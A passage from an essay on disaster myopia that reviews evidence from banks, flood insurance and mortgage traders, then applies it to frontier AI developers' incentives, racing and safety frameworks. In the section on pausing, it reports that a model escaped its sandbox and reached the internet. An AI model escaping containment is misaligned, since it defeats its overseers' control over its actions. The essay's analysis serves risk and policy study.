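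But keeping the apartment does not show that he thinks a spill is impossible. If living by the sea is worth €6,000 a year more to him than the alternatives, he should stay unless the chance of a spill exceeds 4 percent a year. He could think the chance is 2 percent, know that the bank ought to lend less to hotels, and still sensibly keep the apartment.

This kind of test therefore usually detects people who expected a disaster soon, but often misses people who knew there was a small chance of one and took the risk. Every study of a single crisis has this weakness. A study of many booms can do better because, over enough of them, a small chance of disaster leads to actual losses.

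### Homeowners and floods

Homeowners deciding whether to insure against floods don't have to worry about a bonus or a boss. If they also neglect rare disasters, bad incentives at work can't be the whole explanation.

Guttentag and Herring rely here on surveys that Howard Kunreuther and others published in 1978, covering 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake-prone areas. The surveys supported both the availability heuristic and the threshold heuristic as explanations of who bought insurance.

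Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases across the United States over eighteen years and 643 large floods. The federal government sets the premiums and does not raise them for people whose homes have flooded, so a change in purchases probably reflects a change in what homeowners expect. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person rose by as much as 9 percent and then declined. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

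Most of these communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood should have changed a well-informed estimate very little. Gallagher simulated homeowners who applied Bayes' rule to fifty years of floods, and their estimates did not match the pattern of real flood insurance purchases. Purchases also rose in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, by about a third as much as in the flooded community. Homeowners in the dry communities reacted just as strongly when the flooded community's history was unlike their own.

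This fits the availability heuristic, but Gallagher cannot separate forgetting from ordinary turnover. If people who remember a flood move away and newcomers replace them, purchases will fall even though nobody has forgotten the flood. Purchases did fall faster in communities with growing populations.

Some homeowners may also have good reasons to skip insurance. Gallagher notes that premiums for most of them are 30 to 40 percent higher than the expected damage, and that victims of a declared disaster can get cheap federal loans and some cash. But the aid was available throughout, so it does not easily explain why people bought insurance after a flood and later dropped it. And according to *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, fewer than 60 percent of homeowners in high-risk flood zones buy insurance, even though their premiums cover only two-thirds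 of the cost of insuring them.

### Did mortgage traders avoid buying houses?

Bankers might judge danger better than homeowners, especially in their own line of business. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by studying people who turned American mortgages into securities, or traded those securities, before house prices collapsed. If these people knew a crash was coming, they should at least have stopped buying more expensive houses for themselves.

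The researchers took 400 names from the attendance list of the securitization industry's main conference in January 2006. Most were middle managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors. The researchers used public property records to trace every home these people had owned. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law.

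The table shows the number of transactions per homeowner. A sale counts only if the owner did not replace the home within six months.

| Transactions per homeowner | Securitization staff | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold, 2005 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.060 |
| Homes sold, 2006 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| Second homes bought or moves to a pricier home, 2004 | 0.097 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
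| Second homes bought or moves to a pricier home, 2005 | 0.121 | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| Second homes bought or moves to a pricier home, 2006 | 0.073 | 0.065 | 0.062 |

In 2005, close to the peak, about 12% of homeowners among the securitization staff bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one, compared with 7% among the analysts. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and for how many people already had several homes. The difference between the securitization staff and the lawyers was not statistically significant. The gap between the securitization staff and the analysts was about four times as large in Southern California, where prices rose and fell most, as in New York, though few people in the sample lived there. Over the whole decade, the securitization staff also did significantly worse on their home trades than the other two groups.

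Large bonuses might explain the buying, since the average recorded income of the securitization staff who bought homes rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. But people who expected a crash in their own market should also have expected their bonuses to stop. The securitization staff still paid about as much relative to their incomes as the other groups did, and in 2007–2009 they were quicker to sell the homes they had bought during the boom.

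Cheng and colleagues add some cautions. They could not see people's other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere, though such bets were hard to make. The securitization staff did not have subprime mortgages themselves, so they could have doubted those loans while trusting the market for their own homes. The evidence contradicts the strong hypothesis that they knew a crash was likely and close. Someone who put the chance of a crash at a few percent a year might still have bought a beach house.

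### What did bank chiefs lose, and what had they already taken out?

Chief executives had more information about their banks than middle managers, and more money at stake. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined 98 American banks and found that, at the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times that year's pay.

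An executive who saw the crisis coming could have sold shares in 2007. More than three-quarters reported no sales between then and the end of 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any of them had bought protection against a fall in share price. They lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though a few very large losses raised that figure, and the median loss was $5.1 million.

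Fahlenbrach and Stulz also compared banks with one another and found that those whose chief executives had large stakes did worse in the crisis. If executives with little to lose had caused the trouble, these banks should have done better. The study measured a chief executive's stake by how many dollars he gains when the share price rises 1 percent. A stake one standard deviation larger went with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower during the crisis. Banks that had paid bigger cash bonuses did no worse than others, once the comparison allowed for differences such as size.

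In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) object to drawing conclusions from the final losses alone. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman had taken out from 2000 until their firms collapsed. The chief executives of both firms became famous for losing more than $900 million each, but that figure measures only how far the shares they still held had fallen from their peak price in early 2007.

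| Top five executives, 2000–2008 (millions of 2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Neither firm made its executives repay any bonuses. Both teams sold shares every year, and between 2000 and 2007 they sold more than they still held in 2008. Lehman's chief executive started with a stake worth about $301 million and took out about $523 million over the period.

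An executive who sells some shares each year gains from whatever raises this year's price, and he keeps the money even if the firm fails later. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that the executives had reason to take excessive risks, despite their losses at the end, but do not claim that this reason drove the executives' decisions. They also agree with Fahlenbrach and Stulz that the executives did not foresee the collapse, because executives who did would have sold the rest of their shares.

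The executives' net gain is an imperfect measure of temptation, because it should be compared with what they would have earned by running a safer firm, and nobody knows that figure. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives would have made much more if their firms had survived. Regular selling also has an innocent explanation, because people paid in a single company's shares have good reason to diversify their savings.

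The same problem affects a wider study of the fourteen largest American financial institutions, Sanjai Bhagat and Bolton's *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, which mostly agrees with Bebchuk and colleagues. Maclean's, in *Another CEO scandal?*, reports the study's finding that executives were thirty times more likely to sell their bank's shares than to buy them. This is weak evidence that they expected a crash, because executives receive shares as part of their pay and seldom need to buy any.

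The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their evidence could apply to the same person. The losses are good evidence that most bank chiefs did not expect a crash in 2008. The earlier sales show that executives in at least two firms could profit from a danger that might not materialize for years.

### Did shareholders see what managers missed?

Bank share prices offer another way to tell whether managers misjudged a danger or knowingly took it. If managers knew about the danger and took it for the sake of their bonuses, alert shareholders should have paid less for the bank's shares. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, tested whether they did, using bank shares in twenty developed economies from 1920 to 2012.

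Share prices can reveal how likely investors think a crash is. Suppose bank shares will lose 60 percent if there is a crash in the next three years, and the true chance of one is 30 percent. Investors who know this will hold the shares only if they expect to gain at least 26 percent when there is no crash, which is enough to break even on average. Investors who put the chance at 5 percent will settle for a gain of about 3 percent, and will lose an average of about 16 percent per boom.

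Baron and Xiong measured a credit boom by how much bank lending had grown relative to the economy over the previous three years. Large booms made a crash in bank shares more likely. Investors who recognized this risk would have paid less for the shares and so earned higher returns on average. Instead, after the largest 5 percent of booms, bank shares returned 37.3 percent less than a safe investment over the next three years.

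A greater appetite for risk could explain why investors accepted low returns, but not why they accepted returns this far below zero. These returns already include the effects of any government rescue that came, so the hope of a rescue doesn't explain them either, unless investors overestimated how much it would help. This makes the returns stronger evidence that investors misjudged the danger than the narrow interest margins on Latin American loans in the 1970s, which had other possible causes.

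Baron and Xiong also guarded against hindsight by identifying each boom using only information available at the time. Large booms are rare and often hit several countries at once, but the losses were still statistically significant when the researchers grouped the booms into nineteen historical episodes. The pattern also held from 1950 to 2003, a period that excludes the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis.

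The evidence concerns shareholders, though, and bank managers may have known more. Many shares also belong to funds, whose managers may hold bank stocks in a boom because they fear falling behind their rivals. Baron and Xiong conclude only that if shareholders do not see the risk, a manager who takes it is not defying them, and they may even encourage him. Giving shareholders more control over banks would then do little to prevent the next crisis. This could also explain why banks whose chief executives had the largest stakes did worst.

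### Ten good years in a computer model

People can also underestimate a danger because their models use data only from good years. Haldane compared the period from October 1998 to June 2007, which he called the "Golden Decade", with British records that in some cases go back to the seventeenth century. The standard deviation of economic growth was about four times as high over the long run as in that decade. The ratio was five for unemployment and seven for inflation.

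British banks had to simulate the kind of recession that comes once in twenty-five years. As of 2007, the economy had shrunk by 1.4 percent in its worst year of the previous twenty-five. The longer historical record suggests that a once-in-twenty-five-years recession would shrink it by 3.8 percent.

Haldane then calculated how these differences would affect the price of put options, which insure their owner against a fall in share prices by paying out if shares drop below an agreed level. He supposed that a firm had sold such options in mid-2007 and priced them using only the Golden Decade. If the long record was the better guide, the firm would have charged about 45 percent too little for options that paid out as soon as prices fell below their current level, and nearly 90 percent too little for options that paid out only after prices had halved.

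Estimating risk from a calm period makes the worst events look almost impossible. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under the usual bell curve, Haldane points out, even a 7.26-standard-deviation daily loss should happen only about once in the life of the universe, so the sensible conclusion is that the risk model was wrong.

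These calculations show how badly a model can go wrong when it is based only on data from good years, but they do not show what anybody believed. The option prices are Haldane's illustration, not prices he observed. The model would have produced the same numbers whether a bank used ten years of data because its staff thought the world had become safer, because detailed daily figures did not go back further, or because low estimates of risk allowed more lending and bigger bonuses.

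### Don't people exaggerate small chances?

People often give small probabilities too much weight, for example when they buy lottery tickets or pay extra to insure against minor mishaps. Disaster myopia seems to conflict with this well-known finding in psychology, but in many of the experiments behind the finding, people read the exact odds before they chose. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds with others who had to learn them by trying each gamble repeatedly. Rare outcomes had too much influence on people who read the odds and too little on those who learned them from experience.

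Arithmetic explains some of this difference. Suppose a gamble carries a 4 percent chance of a large loss, and people try it fifteen times before deciding. About 54 percent of them will never see the loss and may ignore it. Another 34 percent will see it once and could reasonably put the chance at 1 in 15, or 6.7 percent, which is too high. The estimates are right on average, even though more than half of the people have never experienced the loss. Those who have just seen it may overreact, as homeowners seem to do after a flood.

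Bankers in the 1970s had to learn from experience because nobody could tell them the odds that a country would default. Guttentag and Herring report that between 1971 and 1980 Citibank lost an average of 0.29 percent of its foreign loans and 0.70 percent of its domestic ones. A banker judging by those ten years would have concluded that lending abroad was safer than lending at home.

A firm that has written down its own failure scenario doesn't have to judge the odds from experience alone. Once the coastal bank's analyst puts a figure of 0.1 percent in her report, Hertwig's result suggests that the directors might worry too much. But they have also had forty quiet years, so their reaction depends on which influences them more, the figure or their experience.

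In *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?*, Cai and Song (2015) ran an experiment with farmers who could buy weather insurance. Some played a game that simulated disasters, some learned the probability of a disaster, and some did both. The game raised actual purchases by 46 percent without changing how likely the farmers thought a disaster was. Learning the probability also had a strong effect, and among farmers who did both, learning the probability mattered more than the game.

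If directors behaved like these farmers, they would give more weight to a number in a report than to their own experience. But the farmers had played only a few rounds of a game, while a director may have forty years in business, and the farmers gained nothing by rejecting the number. Directors may distrust an estimate based on little data, or may not want to give up the profits from hotel lending. When a board sets aside a written estimate without offering a better one, distrust or self-interest is a more likely explanation than forgetting.

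### How each makes the other worse

Cheng and colleagues point out that bad incentives and false beliefs could have strengthened each other in mortgage lending. Suppose a lender can check a borrower's income for €150, and the check cuts the chance of default on a typical €100,000 loan from 10 percent to 4 percent. A default costs the lender €40,000 if house prices have fallen. If they haven't, the lender can sell the house and loses nothing. If the chance of a fall is 10 percent, the check saves 0.06 × €40,000 × 0.10, or €240 on average, so it is worth doing.

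| | Lender keeps the whole loan | Lender sells nine-tenths of it |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the chance of a fall at 10%, correctly | €240 | €24 |
| Puts the chance of a fall at 5% | €120 | €12 |

Checking incomes is worth its cost only in the first case. If a lender makes both mistakes, correcting its forecast alone will not make it start checking, because the check would still save it only €24. Requiring it to keep its loans will not make it start either if it still underestimates the danger.

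Self-interest can also produce the false belief. Cheng and colleagues found that the securitization staff were confident about housing, but the study's tests could not show why. People who earn their living from mortgages may find it easy to believe that mortgages are safe, and they would then buy houses just as people who had made an honest mistake would. A person's investments can therefore show that a belief is sincere, but not whether pay influenced it.

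Misjudgement can produce bad incentives. A board that sees no danger of collapse has little reason to hold back bonuses for several years, because it doesn't expect losses to set against them. According to Bebchuk and colleagues, when Lehman's compensation committee decided on bonuses for 2007, it cited record revenues and profits and credited the executives with "maintaining the Firm's strong risk controls". The top five received about $16 million in cash, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008.

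## Why would the same pressures act on AI developers?

Guttentag and Herring thought that understanding the conditions that encourage disaster myopia mattered more for policy than recognizing its symptoms. They looked for those conditions in international banking and found all of them. Frontier AI developers can be checked for the same conditions, although finding one shows only that a pressure exists, not that a company has given in to it.

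Much of the evidence comes from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025), an article that examines what might lead AI developers to take too little care and whether insurers could correct it. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI products. The company did not pay for the research, but it stands to gain if governments adopt the compulsory insurance he recommends, so his account of developers' failings needs more checking than usual.

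*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes how little outsiders can see of developers' safeguards. Trout is one of its many co-authors, so it is not an independent check on his work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) covers competition between developers.

| Condition in banking | Does it hold for frontier AI developers? | Basis |
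|---|---|---|
| No recent disaster | Yes | Trout |
| Poor information | Yes for outsiders, partly for developers | Brundage and colleagues on outsiders; inference on developers |
| Fast-moving competition | Yes | Trout and Felstead |
| Short tenures | Partly | Trout on staff; inference on leaders |
| Pay tied to short-term results | Probably, through shares | Inference |
| Expected government support | Partly | Trout |
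| Belief in getting out in time | Plausibly | Inference |

### Nothing to remember

The bankers of the 1970s had forgotten the defaults of the 1930s, but AI developers have no disaster of their own to remember, because no AI model has yet caused one on the scale that their leaders warn about. Trout notes that no company has more than a few years' experience with the technology, and that firms tend to manage rare dangers better when they are older and their industry has already had a catastrophe.

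He lists availability bias among the industry's weaknesses, which would make a disaster that has never happened seem very unlikely. However, his evidence comes from insurance buyers and managers in other industries, not from AI companies. The bias could also make such a disaster seem more likely, because films about machines that turn on their makers have made it easy to imagine.

Even a long record would soon go out of date, because AI models change much faster than economies do. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years the models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

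Outsiders know even less than the developers do. Brundage and colleagues call the details of developers' safeguards "largely opaque" to outsiders, and most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Unlike the banks that lent without basic figures, AI developers do study their own models, and some of the answers they need don't exist yet. Their ignorance is therefore weaker evidence than the banks' that nobody has thought about the danger.

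### Losing months instead of customers

An AI developer that takes precautions loses time to its competitors, much as a bank that charged for the risk of a rare shock lost customers to cheaper rivals. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that such a delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

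Trout accepts that competition makes AI products safer in some ways. Customers notice when a model invents facts, so a company that solved this problem would win business. But customers can't compare companies on how well they prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, and preventing one costs money now without bringing a reliable advantage. Rivals can also copy the results of safety research, so the company that funds it bears the whole cost but shares the benefit.

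This pressure is strongest at startups. Trout cites estimates that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Investors who fund such spending expect rapid growth, and a startup that stalls may have to close or sell itself. Its managers are likely to worry more about falling behind than about a rare accident.

Trout cites as evidence of neglect a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the examples of such research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the same share wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". He concludes that developers neglect catastrophic dangers in particular. However, the survey measured experts' preferences, so it doesn't show how much companies spend on safety research.

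### What would developers lose?

Trout quotes John Downer, who has written a book on catastrophic technologies. Downer argues that managers in organizations generally give little attention to very rare accidents because they hold their posts for only a few years and are judged on quarterly earnings. Trout adds that staff at AI companies can easily leave for a competitor because California voids noncompete clauses. However, some of the people who make the biggest decisions have stayed, such as Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic and still runs it.

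Short tenures also matter less if the danger is close. A bank manager who planned to stay three years could expect to leave before a shock that had a 4 percent chance of happening each year. An executive who thinks AI could become catastrophic within a few years can't count on leaving before then.

The evidence on pay is thin. Felstead mentions ever-larger pay packages for leading talent and cites a report that Meta hired one person from Apple for more than $200 million. Anthropic has sold shares to the public at $83 each, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. OpenAI may follow, and in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) asked its chief executive about the timing. If staff receive much of their pay in shares, they can sell some each year and keep the money whatever happens later, as executives did at Bear Stearns and Lehman. But an AI executive might also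 die in the disaster, which is a much stronger reason to be careful than the risk of losing a bonus.

Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness of people who expect the government to absorb their losses. In AI, charity hazard requires a disaster large enough to force the government to act and an industry too important to let fail. He thinks the possible disasters are large enough, and that American administrations of both parties increasingly see the industry as critical. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, also calls the most capable AI systems vital to countries' security.

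The government could help without rescuing the company itself, for example by sending emergency services, compensating victims or awarding favorable contracts. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that such help was quite limited.

Trout also gives reasons for developers to be careful. One is that large companies have a lot to lose. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Many startups would probably go bankrupt and leave victims partly unpaid, while OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money. Trout had earlier argued that developers' inability to pay was the main problem, and he writes that the new conclusion surprised him, which makes it more credible.

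But $20 billion is a limit on insurance, not an estimate of the harm. For example, a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion. A company worth $400 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $400 million, or 4 percent of the total. Even a very rich developer would ignore most of the danger if it cared only about its own money, because outsiders would bear nearly all of the harm.

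Developers would also face a backlash after a disaster. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators turned against nuclear power, and Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. A similar reaction could ruin the whole AI industry, which gives each developer a reason to prevent a disaster. But each also has a reason to leave the effort to others, because a careless company keeps the benefit of its speed and bears only part of the industry's loss. Trout adds that a backlash and a rescue are to some extent alternatives, so a developer that fears a backlash has less reason to count on a rescue.

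### Could a developer pull back in time?

The banks believed that short-term loans would let them get out before a country defaulted. An AI developer may similarly believe that it can stop training a model, or withdraw it from customers, once the model shows signs of danger. Developers have some grounds for this belief. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after a model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and reached the internet. It is unclear how much developers rely on this option when they decide that a danger is acceptable, so the parallel with the banks is an inference.

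A company can switch off a model running on its own computers, but it can't recall a stolen copy. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it.

The fallacy of composition may apply here too. Each developer can pause its own model but not its rivals'. If signs of danger appear when several companies are only months apart, each may fear that stopping will only give the others the lead. Felstead suggests that companies could agree in advance to pause if a model crossed a safety threshold. But the risk of antitrust action may deter them, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

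### The fastest builder

Trout describes technology founders as famously optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks, partly because venture capital rewards very rapid growth. His evidence again concerns founders in general. He also makes a more interesting argument that would hold even if every founder judged the danger without bias.

The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Trout thinks AI development has a similar "winner's curse", because the company willing to build the most powerful AI fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. If accidents were frequent, the company would soon learn of its mistake, but rare ones may not happen until it is too late.

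For example, several developers might be deciding whether to build a model that has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each independently estimates the risk at 1, 4 or 7 percent, all equally likely, so their estimates are right on average. The developer with the lowest estimate builds the model first.

| Number of developers | Average estimate of the one that moves first | Chance that at least one estimates 1% |
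|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 33% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 56% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 87% |

With five developers, the first to move typically estimates the danger at about a third of its true size, even though developers as a group have no bias. If each would go ahead only if it estimated the danger at 1 percent or less, the chance that somebody builds the model rises from 33 percent with one developer to 87 percent with five. Trout notes that this can happen even if all of them want only what is best for the world, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

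The companies could reduce the problem by comparing their estimates before anyone acted. The problem would also be smaller if they made similar errors, as they might when they hire from one another and read the same research. But then they could all miss the same mistake.

### A growing danger and a clean record

The Bayesian bank in the earlier example assumed that the chance of a shock was the same every year. With AI, the risk may grow as models become more capable. Nobody knows how fast, so the table is only an illustration. It starts with an annual risk of 0.1 percent and doubles it each year.

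| Year | Chance of catastrophe that year | Chance of no catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 93.8% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 87.8% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 76.6% |

The industry has a 97 percent chance of getting through the first five years without a catastrophe, yet the danger in the sixth year is 3.2 percent. If the danger had stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been 99.5 percent. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence of whether the danger is rising or constant.

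Someone who began by thinking a steady danger and a doubling one equally likely should still give the doubling one a 49 percent chance after five clean years. Their estimate for the sixth year is 0.49 × 3.2 percent plus 0.51 × 0.1 percent, or about 1.6 percent. In the first year it was 0.1 percent. The bank's estimate fell with every quiet year, but this person's estimate should rise sixteenfold even though nothing has gone wrong. (The real danger might grow more slowly or even shrink, if developers learn to control models faster than the models improve.)

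AI developers also have no base rate to start from. Price suggests the serious accident rate in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for an acceptable danger to the whole species. Establishing a rate that low with 95 percent confidence from experience alone would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Developers release far too few models for that, so they could justify claiming such a low rate only by understanding how the models work.

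There may also be no chance to recover from an AI disaster. After 1982, lenders and regulators learned something from the defaults, and banking went on. A catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, or left people permanently unable to control AI, would leave nobody able to use the lesson. A smaller disaster might come first as a warning, but developers can't rely on that.

### AI leaders say it openly

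A serious objection to comparing AI companies with banks is that the heads of AI companies emphasize the dangers of AI, whereas bankers at Citibank and elsewhere played down the danger before the debt crisis.

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Trout collects other remarks from the same year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

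Both men have kept giving such warnings. In January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for the power that AI will bring. In September, Altman named losing control of AI and concentrating too much power as the two biggest dangers, according to *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026). On November 30, he wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control of the future.

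Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent has imagined a disaster and is not treating its probability as zero, so the threshold heuristic can't explain how these leaders think about AI in general.

AI executives who acknowledge the danger could still underestimate the chance that their own company will cause it. Trout distinguishes myopic people, who underestimate a danger for everyone, from optimistic people, who get the average right but think their own chance is lower. A chief executive could sincerely put the danger from AI at 10 percent and expect it to come from a less careful competitor. The head of every leading developer could believe this, but they can't all be more careful than average.

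The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism of Amodei's November 30 essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The executives March and Shapira studied were similarly confident that good managers could control a danger.

But in the same essay, Amodei also admitted that Anthropic had delayed training its own next model because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. A company that expected danger only from its rivals would have had less reason to wait.

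Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise far too small. He imagines that AI might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level once it begins improving itself, in which case the 14-day waits would add only twelve weeks in total.

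Competition could explain the gap between 14 days and 60 without any misjudgement, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, while a law would hold them back too. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, but his view does not remove that pressure.

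Such pressure can keep a company in the AI race even when its leaders judge the odds correctly. Suppose a chief executive correctly believes that the race has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, including her. If her company drops out, its rivals carry on and the chance falls to 9 percent. Dropping out would save about 80 million lives on average, but she would have to give up the whole business to make her own death slightly less likely, and she may well refuse.

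She may also believe that her company is the most careful one, and that the chance would rise to 11 percent if it left. If she is correct, staying would be the right choice even for someone who cared only about other people. But her fortune also depends on staying, which gives her a strong motive to believe this.

CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes Amodei as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. If he is right, some companies hid a danger that they recognized, which is worse than misjudging it. But he runs an AI company himself, so he has an interest in appearing more honest than his competitors.

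A company's estimate of the danger can also fall without anyone changing their mind, if the most worried people leave. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that the researcher spoke out after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. But the researcher's own estimate shows that some very worried people stay.

### Is the talk marketing?

Some critics think AI leaders talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. In a 2023 editorial that Price quotes, the journal *Nature* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The business news site Quartz said Amodei's January essay read partly as a "positioning statement".

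If this is true, the objection from candor largely fails. Warnings that leaders don't believe are no evidence of what they do believe, and they might privately think a disaster is as unlikely as the bankers did.

Price replies to *Nature* that many leading scientists share the concern, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Price thinks people should ignore attacks on the motives of those who give warnings, unless the motives affect how credible the warning is. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger because companies profit from talking about it. It does not settle whether the companies' leaders are sincere, because their motives do affect their credibility.

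The part of the charge about regulation fits recent events less well, since Altman has welcomed a federal safety framework and Amodei has proposed principles for new laws. But a company can ask for regulation in general and still resist a particular law. Trout cites a 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI rules.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements. Giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice if Amodei is right about how close the race is. Yet Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the news, to $98.85. One morning's trading can't show why, but caution may sometimes be good for business. A warning is most likely to cost a company money when it concerns a model the company is about to sell, so a developer's writing about that model is better evidence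 of its beliefs than its leaders' statements about AI in general.

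## What do AI developers' own risk assessments show?

California, New York and the European Union now require AI developers to assess some of the dangers their models pose. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as of April 2026. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan, called a framework, for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models that only their own staff use. Developers must review their safeguards before they release a model or use it extensively in-house. They must also report on risks from in-house use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same text.

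In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories write scenarios for each large-scale risk they identify, estimate the risk, and decide whether it is acceptable before they go ahead.

Under both systems, the company judges whether a scenario is plausible and also sets the standard for that judgement, much as British banks do in a reverse stress test. Signatories of the EU code define their own criteria for an acceptable risk, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a developer's plan. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

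### How much do the frameworks promise?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It rated each company on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a supporting quotation and reasoning for each score. Anthropic had the highest total, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

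The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve. It was 54 percent overall.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low totals are weak evidence of neglect. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop the practices behind the criteria, and the researchers scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. The peer ceiling is stronger evidence, because a company can hardly call a commitment unworkable when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from other industries without any new science. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal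 auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a dedicated executive risk officer.

Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. They assess a list of known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The students and mechanics who saw an incomplete fault tree for a car underestimated the causes missing from it, and a reader of one of these frameworks could easily underestimate the risks it leaves out.

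No company scored as high as 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so they could dismiss almost any scenario without contradicting their own policy. Several measured their risk relative to competitors. If every company does this, standards can fall across the industry while each company still looks normal, as happened with banks' capital.

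### What is a rating of "low" worth?

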